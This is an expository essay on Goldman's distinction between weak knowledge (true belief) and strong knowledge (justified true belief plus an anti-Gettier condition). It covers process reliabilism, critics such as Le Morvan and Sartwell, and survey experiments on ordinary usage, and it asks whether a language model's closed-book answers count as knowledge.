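# Weak knowledge and justified knowledge: Goldman's distinction and the beliefs of machine learning systems

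## Knowledge, true belief and justification

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people get it, and how it differs from an opinion that happens to be right. In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson (2009) argued that the verb "know" has two senses. Weak knowledge is simply true belief. Strong knowledge also requires that the belief be justified and not be true merely by luck. Goldman and Olsson were writing about people, but the same distinction now comes up in discussions of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

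A teacher asks a pupil for the capital of Austria, and the pupil says Vienna. A language model gives the same answer to the same question. Neither can identify where the answer came from. The pupil may have learned it from an atlas, a parent or a quiz show, and has long since forgotten which. The model can produce a plausible sentence about its training data, but it has no record it can consult to find which documents led to the answer. Most people would readily say that the pupil knows, but they hesitate to say so of the model. It isn't obvious why, since the two cases match so far.

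### Justified true belief and the stopped clock

Textbooks usually start from a three-part analysis, in which a person S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. Philosophers shorten this to "JTB" and call it the traditional analysis. Jonathan Ichikawa, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) in 2026, calls that label "a bit of a convenient fiction". The people who spelled out the analysis were mainly its twentieth-century critics.

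The truth condition gives little trouble. Nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, however sure they feel. The belief condition is a little harder, because the analysis requires outright belief, which is close to having settled the question, and not just high confidence. In 1966 Colin Radford described Albert, who takes a quiz on English history convinced that he is guessing. Albert correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died, and he gets most of the other questions right too. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Critics reply either that Albert has a tacit belief or that he doesn't know the date. A pupil who answers "Vienna?" in a questioning tone is in much the same position.

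The analysis requires justification as well as true belief in order to rule out lucky guesses. A man who feels sure, on no basis, that a coin will land tails has a true belief if it does, but hardly anyone would say he knew. Plato's *Theaetetus* has a more everyday case, in which a lawyer's tricks persuade a jury to reach a verdict that happens to be correct. The word "justified" can mislead, because it suggests that the believer has at some point defended the belief. Most people have never tried to justify the belief that five plus five equals ten and wouldn't know where to begin, yet they know it. The analysis requires the belief to have proper support, but the believer need not have argued for it.

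Even so, the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. Suppose a station clock stopped at ten past two some days ago. A traveller glances at it at exactly ten past two and comes to believe that it is ten past two. The belief is true, and it is justified by any everyday standard, since station clocks are mostly right and the traveller has no reason to suspect this one. But a minute later the same glance would have given the traveller a false belief, and it seems wrong to say that the traveller knows the time. Bertrand Russell gave this example in 1948. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a similar one around 770, in which thirsty travellers run towards a mirage and find real water under a rock at that spot. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after a 1963 paper in which Edmund Gettier used two of them against the JTB analysis.

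An obvious repair is to require that the belief not rest on anything false. This handles the clock case, because the traveller relies on the false assumption that the clock is running, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a man sees a robot dog that looks exactly like a real one, and believes that there is a dog in the park. A real dog is there, hidden from his view a few feet away. His belief is true, apparently justified, and arguably not inferred from any other belief, yet it is true only by luck. Philosophers have proposed many other conditions, such as safety, which requires that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. No full analysis has won wide acceptance, and writers who don't want to commit to one often write "JTB + X" and leave X unspecified.

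### Internalism and externalism

Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer. Some take this to mean whatever the believer can reach by reflection, while others take it to mean the believer's mental states, whether or not reflection can reach them. Both groups accept that if two people are exactly alike internally, the same beliefs are justified for both. Externalists deny this because they think justification can also depend on something outside the believer's perspective, such as where the belief came from.

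The dispute is easiest to see when someone has forgotten the source of a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives a version of an example that Goldman used in 1999. Sally believes that broccoli is healthy. In one version she learned this from a reputable source, and in the other from a plainly disreputable one. Years later she has forgotten the source in both versions, and her mental state is now the same in each. An externalist can say that her belief is justified only if the source was reputable, because forgetting a bad source does not improve the justification of a belief based on it. The internalists Richard Feldman and Earl Conee accept that her belief may be justified in both versions, since the conscious quality of her recollection might be enough to justify it even when the source was bad.

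The pupil is in the same position as Sally, but remembers a different fact. If the pupil's belief about Vienna is justified, its justification comes either from something about how remembering it feels now or from the atlas the pupil read in the past.

One can also be an externalist about knowledge without taking a side on justification. Some philosophers, including Hilary Kornblith, hold that knowledge doesn't require justification, only the right kind of link between the belief and the fact.

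### Process reliabilism in four clauses

The best-known externalist theory is Goldman's own. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, began from a list of bad ways to form beliefs: confused reasoning, wishful thinking, reliance on emotional attachment, guesswork and hasty generalization. What they share, he proposed, is that they produce error much of the time. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly produce truth. So a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process behind it is. As a theory of knowledge, in the form that Goldman and Olsson later gave it, process reliabilism credits a person S with knowledge of a proposition p when four conditions hold together, and not otherwise:

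1. p is true;
2. S believes p;
3. a reliable process produced S's belief that p;
4. a suitable anti-Gettier condition holds.

Goldman used "process" to mean a general way of getting from inputs to beliefs, since only a general type of process can have a success rate. The rate need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman and Bob Beddor, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), put the threshold well above one half but otherwise leave it vague, because they consider the ordinary concept of justification vague too. The fourth clause, the anti-Gettier condition, deals with cases like the stopped clock. Reading the time off a public clock is a reliable process, so the traveller meets the other three clauses, and only the fourth can explain why the traveller doesn't know the time.

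Memory needs separate treatment because it can't be expected to turn a false belief into a true one. Goldman requires only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that the beliefs it produces are mostly true when the beliefs it started from were true. The original belief must also have been justified. The forgetful pupil's belief in "Vienna" is therefore still justified if the pupil first acquired it in a reliable way and memory has kept it, even though the pupil couldn't defend it. Goldman explicitly does not assume that someone with a justified belief can state a justification for it, or even has one.

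### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, its parameters, with more or less random values. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model text from an enormous corpus. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. The objective is to minimize the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the fragment at position t. Over many sentences about Austria, this raises the probability of "Vienna" after "the capital of Austria is". The formula has no term for truth, and any grounds a text gives for a claim are just more text to predict. In *LMEnt* (2025), a study that followed facts through pretraining, the model began acquiring facts in the first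 20,000 training steps, continued both to learn and to forget them, and learned the largest share in the last 20,000.

Developers then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks instead of merely continuing a text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes pretraining on a mix of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by "post-training" to make the model an assistant with a certain character. Post-training seems to add few facts. According to the survey of earlier research in *The Future of Facts* (2026), it may mostly teach a model to retrieve what it already stored during pretraining, while using it to teach new facts is slow and can lead the model to state falsehoods. Developers do reward good reasoning on some tasks, but nobody goes through the facts one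 by one in either stage and gives the model reasons for each.

In this report, a "learned belief" is a stable disposition, acquired in training, to treat a proposition as true. Philosophers dispute whether such a disposition is belief in the full sense, and the term isn't meant to settle the matter.

Current systems also draw on more than learned beliefs. Many now search the web or write out long reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to work done after initial training, including letting models use more computing power while they produce an answer. Anthropic accordingly tests models on factual questions "closed-book", with nothing to look up, separately from tasks that involve searching. On the closed-book questions, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers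 and more wrong ones. A model that has just found Vienna on a government website is more like a pupil with the atlas open, and it can at least cite the page. The puzzle about the model that can't say how it came by its answer concerns the closed-book case, though learned beliefs presumably still affect which pages a system looks for and how it interprets them.

### Two meanings of "unjustified"

People who call a model's belief unjustified may mean that no reliable process produced it. They may also mean that the model holds it without reasons. These are different charges. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, much of the quarrel over Goldman's theory turns on this one word, since "justification" suggests having reasons, or even the act of giving them, and yet one can also use it for whatever ties a belief closely enough to the truth. (The same article warns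 against treating the whole debate as verbal.)

The pupil who has forgotten the atlas shows that a belief can be reliably produced and held without reasons. A person can also have good reasons for a belief but not hold it because of them. Ichikawa describes a woman, Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe that it is because she takes a black cat crossing the street as a sign. Similarly, a language model asked why Vienna is the capital can produce a reasonable paragraph on the Austrian constitution, but its answer that Vienna is the capital may not have depended on any of those reasons.

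Given how training works, the criticism that a system has no reasons for its closed-book answers seems fair on its face. But whether those answers are unreliable has to be measured. The training procedure alone doesn't settle it, because a system that learns to predict text might be right about nearly every capital city and wrong about half the minor treaties.

In 1988 Goldman also distinguished strong from weak justification, and weak justification is unrelated to weak knowledge. Mattey explains in *Reliabilism*, a set of lecture notes, that a weakly justified belief comes from an unreliable method, but nobody can blame the believer for holding it. The example is a member of a pre-scientific culture who makes a prediction by astrology, which everyone around approves of, and who has no way to find out that it doesn't work. That prediction may well be false, in which case the believer has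 weak justification but no knowledge of any kind. A pupil who picks up "Vienna" from a classmate known to make things up has weak knowledge, because the belief is true, but lacks weak justification, because the pupil should have known better than to accept it.

In which sense, if any, does the model know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and how much should that matter when people decide whether to trust such a system or correct it? It matters little in this example, because nearly everyone who might ask can recognize the right answer. But when the person asking doesn't already know the answer, the truth of the model's learned belief is no help unless there is some ground, independent of the answer itself, for expecting it to be true. Correction raises a different difficulty. People who believe something for a reason will often drop it when the reason fails, and it is unclear what could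 play that role for a disposition produced by a vast number of small numerical adjustments.

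## The view that true belief is enough for a weak kind of knowledge

The pupil and the language model both answer "Vienna". The least demanding way to credit either with knowledge is to use "know" in Goldman's weak sense, in which knowing something is believing it when it is true. A model then knows that Vienna is the capital of Austria if it has the learned belief, provided that a learned belief counts as a belief at all. Goldman wanted this weak sense so that he could evaluate newspapers, courts and other institutions by how far they lead people to believe truths. His critics have mostly disputed his claim that "know" has this sense in everyday English.

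### Four uses of "knowledge"

In *Pathways to Knowledge*, a collection from 2002, Goldman separated four things that people mean by "knowledge". Le Morvan (2005), in *Goldman on Knowledge as True Belief*, lists them before arguing against one of them:

1. belief;
2. institutionalized belief;
3. true belief;
4. justified true belief, plus whatever it takes to deal with Gettier cases.

The first two turn up mostly in academic writing. A historian might say that bloodletting belonged to the medical knowledge of 1750, meaning that doctors believed in it and medical schools taught it. Goldman calls these uses "loose", because they stretch the ordinary word for a technical purpose. He calls true belief and justified true belief "strict" uses. A strict use, by his definition, matches some standard sense of the word in colloquial English, and he leaves it to epistemologists who attend to ordinary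 usage to say which senses are standard. Hardly anyone in the field would dispute that justified true belief, with its Gettier clause, comes close to a standard sense. Goldman's addition is that true belief is one too, so that in this weak sense a person who knows p simply possesses the information that p. (Le Morvan objects in passing that a network server can possess information without believing it.)

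Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, explained why he objected to accounts of knowledge that leave out truth. He says social constructivists treat knowledge as whatever a community believes. He cites the sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that the pharaoh Ramses II could not have died of tuberculosis because Robert Koch discovered the bacillus only in 1881. The weak sense of knowledge requires truth but not justification, which Goldman thought was a trickier topic.

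### The Vienna case

Goldman's main example comes from the philosopher John Hawthorne. Someone asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. To answer, you count the people who have the information, without asking how they got it. In Goldman and Olsson's version, you would count even a person who heard it from someone they knew to be untrustworthy. In Goldman's own version, a teacher counts a pupil as knowing even when the teacher has evidence that the pupil's grounds are poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example. If you are planning a surprise party for Eugene and a friend asks whether he knows about it, "yes" may be the right answer just because Eugene believes there will be a party.

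Goldman had offered two more pieces of linguistic evidence in 1999. "Jane knows that p" can mean the same as "Jane is aware that p", and if p is true, whether Jane is aware of it seems to depend only on whether she believes it. People also say "You don't want to know what happened while you were gone." Goldman argued that they are warning the hearer against learning the truth, and that it would be odd to interpret them as warning against having a justified belief in it.

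All of these sentences sound natural, but so do many sentences that aren't strictly true. For example, someone might call the fridge empty while knowing there is mustard in it. The encyclopedia therefore mentions the option of treating "Eugene knows" as loose talk or hyperbole. Hawthorne was more cautious than Goldman and treated a weak sense of "know" as only one of several possible explanations of his example.

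### The argument from ignorance

Goldman and Olsson therefore tried to derive the weak sense from how "know" and "ignorant" are related. Their example involves a true proposition, p, and a person, Diane.

1. Diane is ignorant of p if and only if she doesn't know p.
2. If Diane believes p, on whatever grounds, she is not ignorant of p.
3. So if Diane believes p, she knows p.

They support step 1 with pairs of near-synonyms. Diane is either aware of the fact or ignorant of it, and she either has the information or is uninformed. There seems to be no third possibility. Step 2 relies on the oddness of calling someone ignorant of a fact they fully believe. Since knowing p also requires believing it, the conclusion implies that someone knows a truth exactly when they believe it.

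The strong sense doesn't give this result. If knowledge is justified true belief plus an anti-Gettier condition, Diane can fail to know p in three ways: she may not believe it, she may believe it without justification, or she may believe it with justification but be right by luck. She is ignorant of p only in the first case. It would then be a mistake to infer from "Diane doesn't know" that Diane is ignorant, yet people do so all the time. The argument works whether "unjustified" means that Diane's belief came from an unreliable process or merely that she has no reasons for it, because "ignorant" seems the wrong word for her in both cases.

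Goldman and Olsson anticipate the reply that somebody who believes p on bad grounds *is* ignorant of it, just in a different way from somebody who has never heard of it. They answer that this plainly gets the word wrong, and that such a description would be "highly inaccurate, inappropriate and/or misleading". But their argument needs the description to be false, and the "and/or" allows it to be merely misleading. Calling a pupil ignorant of the Austrian capital when he would answer "Vienna" is certainly misleading, since anyone who heard it would expect him to get the answer wrong, but it could still be true.

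### Scoring practices by the truths they spread

Goldman used the weak sense of knowledge mainly as a tool for evaluating social practices. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), he proposed a "veritistic" social epistemology, which judges these practices by whether they lead people towards true beliefs and away from false ones. His summary, *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000), includes speakers, editors, referees and communication technologies in its scope, so asking a chatbot would count as a practice. Legal rules would count too. Goldman discusses British libel law, which required a newspaper that was being sued to prove what it had printed. Such a rule can keep a false story out of the paper, but it can also keep out a true one that nobody can prove in open court.

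Goldman needed a score to compare practices. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, describes Goldman's main proposal, in which a person's score on a question is their degree of belief in the true answer. If Mary is 80 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow, and it does, she scores 0.8. In Goldman's own example, four people start with confidence of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 in a truth, an average of 0.55. They then apply some practice, such as asking a friend, and end at 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80, an average of 0.75. The practice has raised the average by 0.20, although the third person's confidence in the truth fell.

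Goldman also offered a simpler scale, with 1 for believing the truth, 0.5 for suspending judgment and 0 for rejecting it. Suppose a teacher asks ten pupils whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, lets them talk it over for five minutes, and asks again.

| | Believe it (1) | Undecided (0.5) | Reject it (0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.55 |
| After | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.65 |

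The discussion raises the score by 0.10, even though more pupils are wrong at the end than at the beginning. On this scale, moving from indecision to error lowers the score by as much as moving from indecision to truth raises it. So a practice that made undecided people decide by tossing a coin would, on average, leave the score unchanged. Anyone who thinks that error is worse than ignorance will want a different scale.

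Nobody can score a practice this way without some grip on which answers are true, and Goldman worried about that himself. Olsson replies that many practices do equally well whichever answer is true. Asking a competent meteorologist is as good an idea on a wet day as on a dry one. For practices that favour one answer, he weights the two cases by their probability:

V = P(p) × V(if p is true) + P(not-p) × V(if p is false)

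Suppose a friend predicts rain every day in a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days. Believing the friend completely scores an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, which is worse than the 0.5 for staying undecided.

A belief's score on this scale doesn't depend on where the belief came from. Everyone who believes a rumour that happens to be true scores 1. But grading rumour as a practice requires averaging over many rumours, including the false ones, and that average is close to a measure of reliability. Goldman notes the parallel with the belief-forming processes in his theory of justification. So he could leave justification out of the score for a single belief and still distinguish good sources from bad ones.

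Elke Brendel, in *Truth and Weak Knowledge in Goldman's Veritistic Social Epistemology*, doubts that Goldman showed that a weak notion of knowledge exists. She adds that such a notion, even if defensible, might separate knowledge from epistemic value, which would conflict with his purpose for it. The lucky rumour may be an example, since the people who believe it have knowledge in this sense without having done anything well as inquirers. Goldman can reply that he placed the value in the truth of the belief from the start. Even if English has no weak sense of "know", he could call what he measures "true belief" without changing any of the scores.

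### Sartwell and Levi: all knowledge is true belief

Isaac Levi, in 1980, and Crispin Sartwell, in two papers from 1991 and 1992, held that "know" has no strong sense and only means "believe truly". Goldman and Olsson call these positions radical.

Sackris and Beebe set out Sartwell's reasoning in *Is Justification Necessary for Knowledge?*. Sartwell argues that people ask for justification because it is usually the best way to find out whether a belief is true. This makes justification a test for knowledge, and a test needn't be part of what it tests for. People also sometimes attribute knowledge without requiring justification. Suppose a father believes, against overwhelming evidence, that his son is innocent of a crime, and believes it only because the young man is his son. If the son turns out to be innocent, Sartwell thinks we would naturally say that the father knew it all along.

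The standard counterexample is a man who picks the winning horse by closing his eyes and putting a finger on the racing form. Sartwell replies that the man only hopes the horse will win and doesn't believe it. That seems right about guesses, but in other cases the person does believe the claim. A patient in a mental hospital believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because voices in her head told her. Sartwell accepts that she knows it. He says that people who ask her "How do you know?" may want to find out whether she is worth listening to on other subjects. In his view, her answer shows that she isn't, but not that she lacks this piece of knowledge.

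Jonathan Kvanvig argued that the claim that everybody knows simple arithmetic is false, and sounds natural only because exceptions like this patient are so rare. He also attacked Sartwell's general principle that a means to a goal can't be part of the goal, since getting a hundred dollars is both a step towards having a million dollars and part of having it. Sackris and Beebe concede the principle, but reply that knowledge doesn't build up as evidence accumulates, so the example doesn't show that justification is part of knowledge. William Lycan objected that if Sartwell's theory is true and Sartwell believes it, then Sartwell knows what knowledge is. Lycan thought it absurd to credit anyone with knowing something so controversial. Sackris and Beebe see nothing absurd in it, and it is hard to disagree with them, since a theory of knowledge that nobody could know to be true would be in a worse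 position.

The patient is a more serious problem for Sartwell than for Goldman. Many people are inclined both to say that she knows and to deny it. Goldman can explain this by saying that she has weak knowledge but lacks strong knowledge. Sartwell recognizes only one sense of "know", so he has to explain away the inclination to deny that she knows.

### Billy, Sid and the made-up capitals

Le Morvan thinks the Vienna case looks convincing only because it is so short, and he fills in the details in three ways. In each, a pupil called Billy confidently answers "Vienna".

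If the teacher doesn't ask Billy for his grounds, she will probably say that he knows. But she may be assuming that his true belief is also justified, because people who assert something normally imply that they have a reason to think it true, and we normally assume that people have reasons for their beliefs. A reviewer of the paper objected that classrooms are special, since pupils are rewarded for confident right answers and so have a motive to bluff. Le Morvan replied that a bluffing pupil doesn't believe the answer, in which case the example doesn't illustrate even weak knowledge.

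Now suppose the teacher does ask, and Billy says he has just read it in the excellent geography textbook in front of him. She counts him as knowing, but he now has justification too.

In the last version, the teacher asks Billy for some other capitals. He says that the capital of France is Pienna, that of Japan Sienna, that of Nigeria Bienna and that of New Zealand Lienna. Billy believes whatever his friend Sid whispers to him, and Sid has been making up names as a joke, one of which happened to be right. Le Morvan finds it very implausible that the teacher would still say Billy knows the capital of Austria, though she might grant that he has a true belief about it. Billy has a reason of sorts, because Sid told him, but Sid is not a reliable source. The example therefore suggests that reliability can matter to ordinary talk of knowing even where nobody has asked for reasons.

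This is the best of the objections to the Vienna case, because Goldman had said that the teacher would count the pupil as knowing even given evidence that his grounds were poor. The objection does less damage to the later argument from ignorance. If Billy were asked to book a flight to the Austrian capital, he would book one to Vienna. He is plainly ignorant of the capital of France, but it would be strange to call him ignorant of the capital of Austria. The teacher may also be reluctant partly because she has just heard four absurd answers and is not inclined to say that Billy knows his capitals.

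Le Morvan argues that being aware of something takes more than believing it truly. He describes a brain experiment that goes wrong. Electrical stimulation makes a person believe that there is an odd number of people in the hospital, and this happens to be true. Nobody would say that this person is *aware* that the number is odd. Le Morvan agrees with Goldman that "knows" and "is aware" can be synonyms, but he denies that either means "truly believes", because awareness requires some contact with the fact, typically perceptual or causal. A reviewer wondered whether such an isolated conviction would count as a belief, and Le Morvan answered that the stimulation could instead produce a whole group of beliefs about the hospital. He adds that Goldman should be sympathetic, since Goldman is an externalist and externalists take justification to mean that a belief was produced in the right way. He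 also observes that "You don't want to have a true belief about what happened" is about as clumsy a paraphrase of "You don't want to know what happened" as the one that includes "justified".

Le Morvan's last objection grants Goldman the weak sense but denies that it is standard. Goldman had tied strictness to what epistemologists identify as standard usage, and epistemologists overwhelmingly hold that true belief isn't enough for knowledge. By Goldman's own test, then, the weak sense should count as a loose use. One reply is that Goldman asked only that a strict use match *some* standard sense, and a consensus about what the main sense requires doesn't rule out another. The Stanford Encyclopedia now has a section on "lightweight knowledge", though it leaves open whether there is such a thing. Still, Le Morvan is right that Goldman gave no separate argument that the weak sense is standard,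 which doesn't follow from the fact that people sometimes use the word that way.

### Whether ignorance is the lack of knowledge or of true belief

Goldman and Olsson's argument depends on what it means to be ignorant of a truth, which Rik Peels and Le Morvan later debated from 2010 to 2012. Peels argued that it means lacking a true belief about that truth, while Le Morvan defended what he called the standard view, that it means lacking knowledge of it.

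Peels's view is appealing partly because of how we judge excuses. Imagine a nurse who firmly believes, correctly but without evidence, that a syringe contains the wrong drug, and gives the injection anyway. She can hardly plead ignorance afterwards. In 2005, Le Morvan responded to a reviewer who had raised a similar case. The reviewer pointed out that when we decide whether someone is responsible for a death, we ask whether they knew what their actions would lead to, and seem to care only whether they were confident of it. Le Morvan replied that if only confidence matters, the case supports using "knowledge" for mere belief, a use Goldman himself calls loose. He added that we hold only rational agents responsible, and they presumably have reasons for the beliefs they act on. The first reply leaves out the fact that the death did happen, so the belief was true. The second doesn't cover the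 nurse, who is rational in general but has no reason for this particular belief.

If Peels is right, step 2 of the argument from ignorance holds, because nobody who believes a truth is ignorant of it. But step 1 then fails for knowledge in the strong sense, and the nurse can be neither knowledgeable nor ignorant. If Le Morvan is right, step 1 holds, step 2 fails, and the nurse is ignorant. Goldman and Olsson need both steps. Each sounds right on its own, and they think a weak sense of "know" best explains why. A more modest explanation would follow Kvanvig's remark about arithmetic. Perhaps people treat "doesn't know" and "is ignorant" as interchangeable because they seldom have to think about someone who is right on bad grounds.

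### What ordinary speakers say

Both sides appeal to what people would say, so several teams have run experiments. Sackris and Beebe gave each of 189 undergraduates one of five stories in which someone comes to believe a truth through a delusion or a dream. In one, demons in Jordan's head tell him, correctly, that 125 is the square root of 15,625. These beliefs are unjustified in both senses, since no reliable process produced them and the characters have no good reasons for them. The students rated the claim that the character knew the fact on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages for the five stories ran from 3.76 to 4.85, and only two were significantly above the neutral point of 4. Overall, 54.5 per cent of the students agreed that the character knew and 34.3 per cent disagreed. If ordinary people thought that knowledge required justification, most of the students should have disagreed.

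In another study, 352 people read about characters who believed something against the evidence. One character, John, feels sure that his daughter didn't commit a murder, and he turns out to be right when the real murderer confesses. Some participants rated whether John "knew all along", and others rated how likely she was to be innocent, given the information he had. The averages were 4.43 for knowledge and 3.62 for likelihood. For a husband convinced that his wife would survive a cancer that her doctors thought almost hopeless, the averages were 4.50 and 2.94. These characters lack evidence, but the study didn't ask participants about reliability.

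Sackris and Beebe also tested Sartwell's claim that guesses aren't beliefs. Their 98 students tended to deny that lucky guessers had believed what they guessed, with averages between 2.67 and 3.21. In two of the three stories, however, the question was whether the guesser had believed they would win a whole office competition, which is easy to deny.

Nolte, Rose and Turri, in *Experimental Evidence that Knowledge Entails Justification*, noticed that nobody had asked participants whether the beliefs were justified. When they put both questions to 261 people about five similar stories, "justified" scored slightly higher than "knows", 3.99 against 3.73 on a scale from 1 to 6. That result depended on the wording, because a father may be "justified" in standing by his daughter in a sense unrelated to evidence. When the researchers asked another 261 people whether *the evidence* justified the father's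 belief, the average for his story was 2.77, while "knows" scored 4.60. Taken by itself, this second result supports the view that people count some true beliefs as knowledge even without good reasons for them.

Nolte and colleagues suspected that participants were describing the situation from the father's point of view. So they asked 105 people to choose between saying that he "only thinks he knows" and that he "actually does know", and only 24.8 per cent chose "actually does know". In a last experiment, 275 people chose between similar pairs of options for both justification and knowledge. They attributed justification in 47 per cent of answers and knowledge in 32 per cent. Nolte and colleagues concluded that knowledge does require justification on the ordinary view.

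Gonnerman, Poag and colleagues, in *In Our Shoes or the Protagonist's?*, tested the same suspicion and ended up doubting it. When people could only agree or disagree, 74.7 per cent said that a boy who had dreamed Pythagoras's theorem already knew it, but with the contrasting options only 40.4 per cent did. The researchers then compared two deluded characters, Jordan with his demons and another like him, with students who had learned the same facts from a professor. If the contrasting options only stopped people from taking the character's point of view, they should have affected the ratings for the deluded characters most. Instead, they lowered the ratings for the students about twice as much, and the deluded characters ended up with higher scores. Perhaps the phrase "only thinks he knows" makes people stricter about everyone. If so, neither the 24.8 per cent for the father nor the higher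 figures from the plain question can be taken at face value.

The largest experiment gave yet another result. Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues, in *Justified True Belief revisited*, showed 1,295 American adults short descriptions of a man called Steve and asked whether he knew a scientific claim. They independently varied whether the claim was true, how confident Steve was, and whether his support for it came from scientists or from members of one of two political parties. Participants were 42 percentage points less likely to say Steve knew the claim when he was uncertain than when he was confident, and 18 points less likely when the claim was false than when it was true. The quality of his support made a small difference for a claim in astrophysics and no reliable difference for one about climate change. In the astrophysics version, participants said that a confident Steve with a true belief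 and weak scientific support knew the claim about three-quarters of the time.

People also credited a confident Steve with knowledge nearly half the time when his belief was *false*, which weakens the support these results give to a sense of "know" without justification. Goldman's weak sense can't account for those answers, because it requires truth. They also differ from the results of Gonnerman and colleagues, who found that 72.2 per cent of people credited a deluded student with knowing the name of Canada's finance minister when he had it right, and only 20.5 per cent when he had it wrong. People may have answered from Steve's point of view, since the descriptions included few details about him besides his confidence and the yes-or-no question did nothing to discourage this. Even so, many of the answers fit the first use on Goldman's list, in which knowing is just believing, better than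 they fit the weak sense he defended.

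## The view that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process

Jordan, whose imaginary demons told him the square root of 15,625, lacks strong knowledge on Goldman's theory, whatever ordinary speakers would say about him. His belief is "unjustified" only in the sense that no reliable process produced it. He could cite the demons as his reason, but listening to imaginary demons is an unreliable way to do arithmetic.

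### Why the cause of a belief matters

In 1979 Goldman wanted to explain when a belief is justified without using terms that already evaluate the believer, such as "has good grounds", "has reason to believe" or "knows". Using those terms would have meant explaining one evaluative term by another. He allowed himself to use "believes", "true", "causes" and statistical frequencies.

Several older proposals can meet this restriction, and he found counterexamples to them. One counts a belief as justified if the believer is psychologically unable to doubt it. But during the Watergate affair, someone awed by the presidency may have been unable to doubt Nixon whatever the evidence, and that inability didn't make their trust in him justified.

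Another proposal counts a belief as justified if nobody could hold it falsely. Goldman's counterexample is Humperdink, who takes logic lessons from a man called Elmer Fraud. Fraud teaches that any statement of the form "A or B or C ..." with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink applies this rule to a statement whose seventh part is "I exist", without noticing that this part makes the whole statement true. Nobody could believe the statement and be wrong, because you have to exist to believe anything. But Humperdink's belief isn't justified, since he holds it only because the statement is long.

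Goldman argued that these proposals fail because they ignore why the person holds the belief. A theory of justification has to account for what causes a belief, including what sustains it after it forms. He proposed that the causes that justify beliefs are the reliable ones, and he thought that degrees of justification supported this. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is more justified in believing he has seen one than someone who glimpses it from far away, and distant glimpses are wrong more often.

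### Processes that start from beliefs

Goldman calls vision a belief-independent process, because none of its inputs are beliefs. Reasoning is belief-dependent, since it works on beliefs the person already has, and so is memory when it preserves an earlier belief. Like memory, reasoning need only be conditionally reliable, since even sound reasoning often ends in a falsehood when its premises are false. With this in hand, Goldman could define justified belief in steps:

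1. If a belief results immediately from a belief-independent process that is reliable, it is justified.
2. If a belief results immediately from a belief-dependent process that is at least conditionally reliable, and the beliefs that process started from are justified, it is justified.
3. No other belief is justified.

The definition isn't circular, even though its second clause contains the word "justified". It works like defining your ancestors as your parents and the parents of your ancestors. Each use of the clause takes you one step further back, until you reach beliefs that came directly from perception or a similar process.

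Suppose a woman sees her husband's train ticket on the hall table at noon, remembers at six that it was there, and infers that he missed his train. The first clause covers what she saw, and the second covers her memory and inference. If she had believed the ticket was there only through wishful thinking, her reasoning at six would have been just as good, but her conclusion would not have been justified. Goldman grants that there is something right about reasoning well from a bad starting point, but knowledge requires the whole history of the belief to be sound, which is why he called his view Historical Reliabilism.

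In a note, Goldman mentions a problem with beliefs that result from a long series of steps. Suppose that each step turns a true belief into another true belief nine times in ten, and that later steps never correct an earlier error. After ten steps, the chance that the final belief is true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Yet every step is conditionally reliable, so the definition counts the final belief as justified. Goldman replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such chains, and that a more ambitious theory could make the definition's clauses stricter. His reply is fair if the aim is to describe how people use the word, but it is of little help to anyone who has to rely on the final belief.

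Goldman also confined processes to what happens inside the believer's nervous system, "though with some hesitation". He thought justification depends on how well people handle the information that reaches them, and the quality of that information is partly beyond their control. He left open the separate problem of how broadly to describe a process, known as the generality problem.

### Evidence that Jones ignores

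The three clauses give the wrong answer in the case of a man called Jones. His parents tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and later developed false memories of that year. They made the story up, but Jones has excellent reason to trust them. He still believes his memories. They are genuine products of ordinary memory and perception, so the definition counts his beliefs as justified, but Goldman thought they plainly weren't. Philosophers call what the parents said a defeater, meaning information that removes the justification for a belief by counting against the belief or its source.

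Requiring Jones to believe that his memory is reliable wouldn't solve the problem, because he already stubbornly believes this and his memory beliefs are still unjustified. Goldman also rejected such requirements because he wanted to allow that animals and young children can have justified beliefs, even though they have no opinions about where their beliefs come from.

Goldman instead added the condition that a belief from a reliable process is justified if the believer had no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led him to give the belief up. Jones had such a process, because he could have thought properly about what his parents told him. He would have given up some true beliefs and been worse off if he had done so, but he had no way of knowing that.

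Goldman admitted that "available" is vague. He had in mind such things as recalling evidence people already have and working out what follows from it. He didn't mean that people must collect new evidence before any belief of theirs is justified. He also wondered whether scientific procedures were available to people who lived before science, and he discussed those people again nine years later.

### The isolated believer

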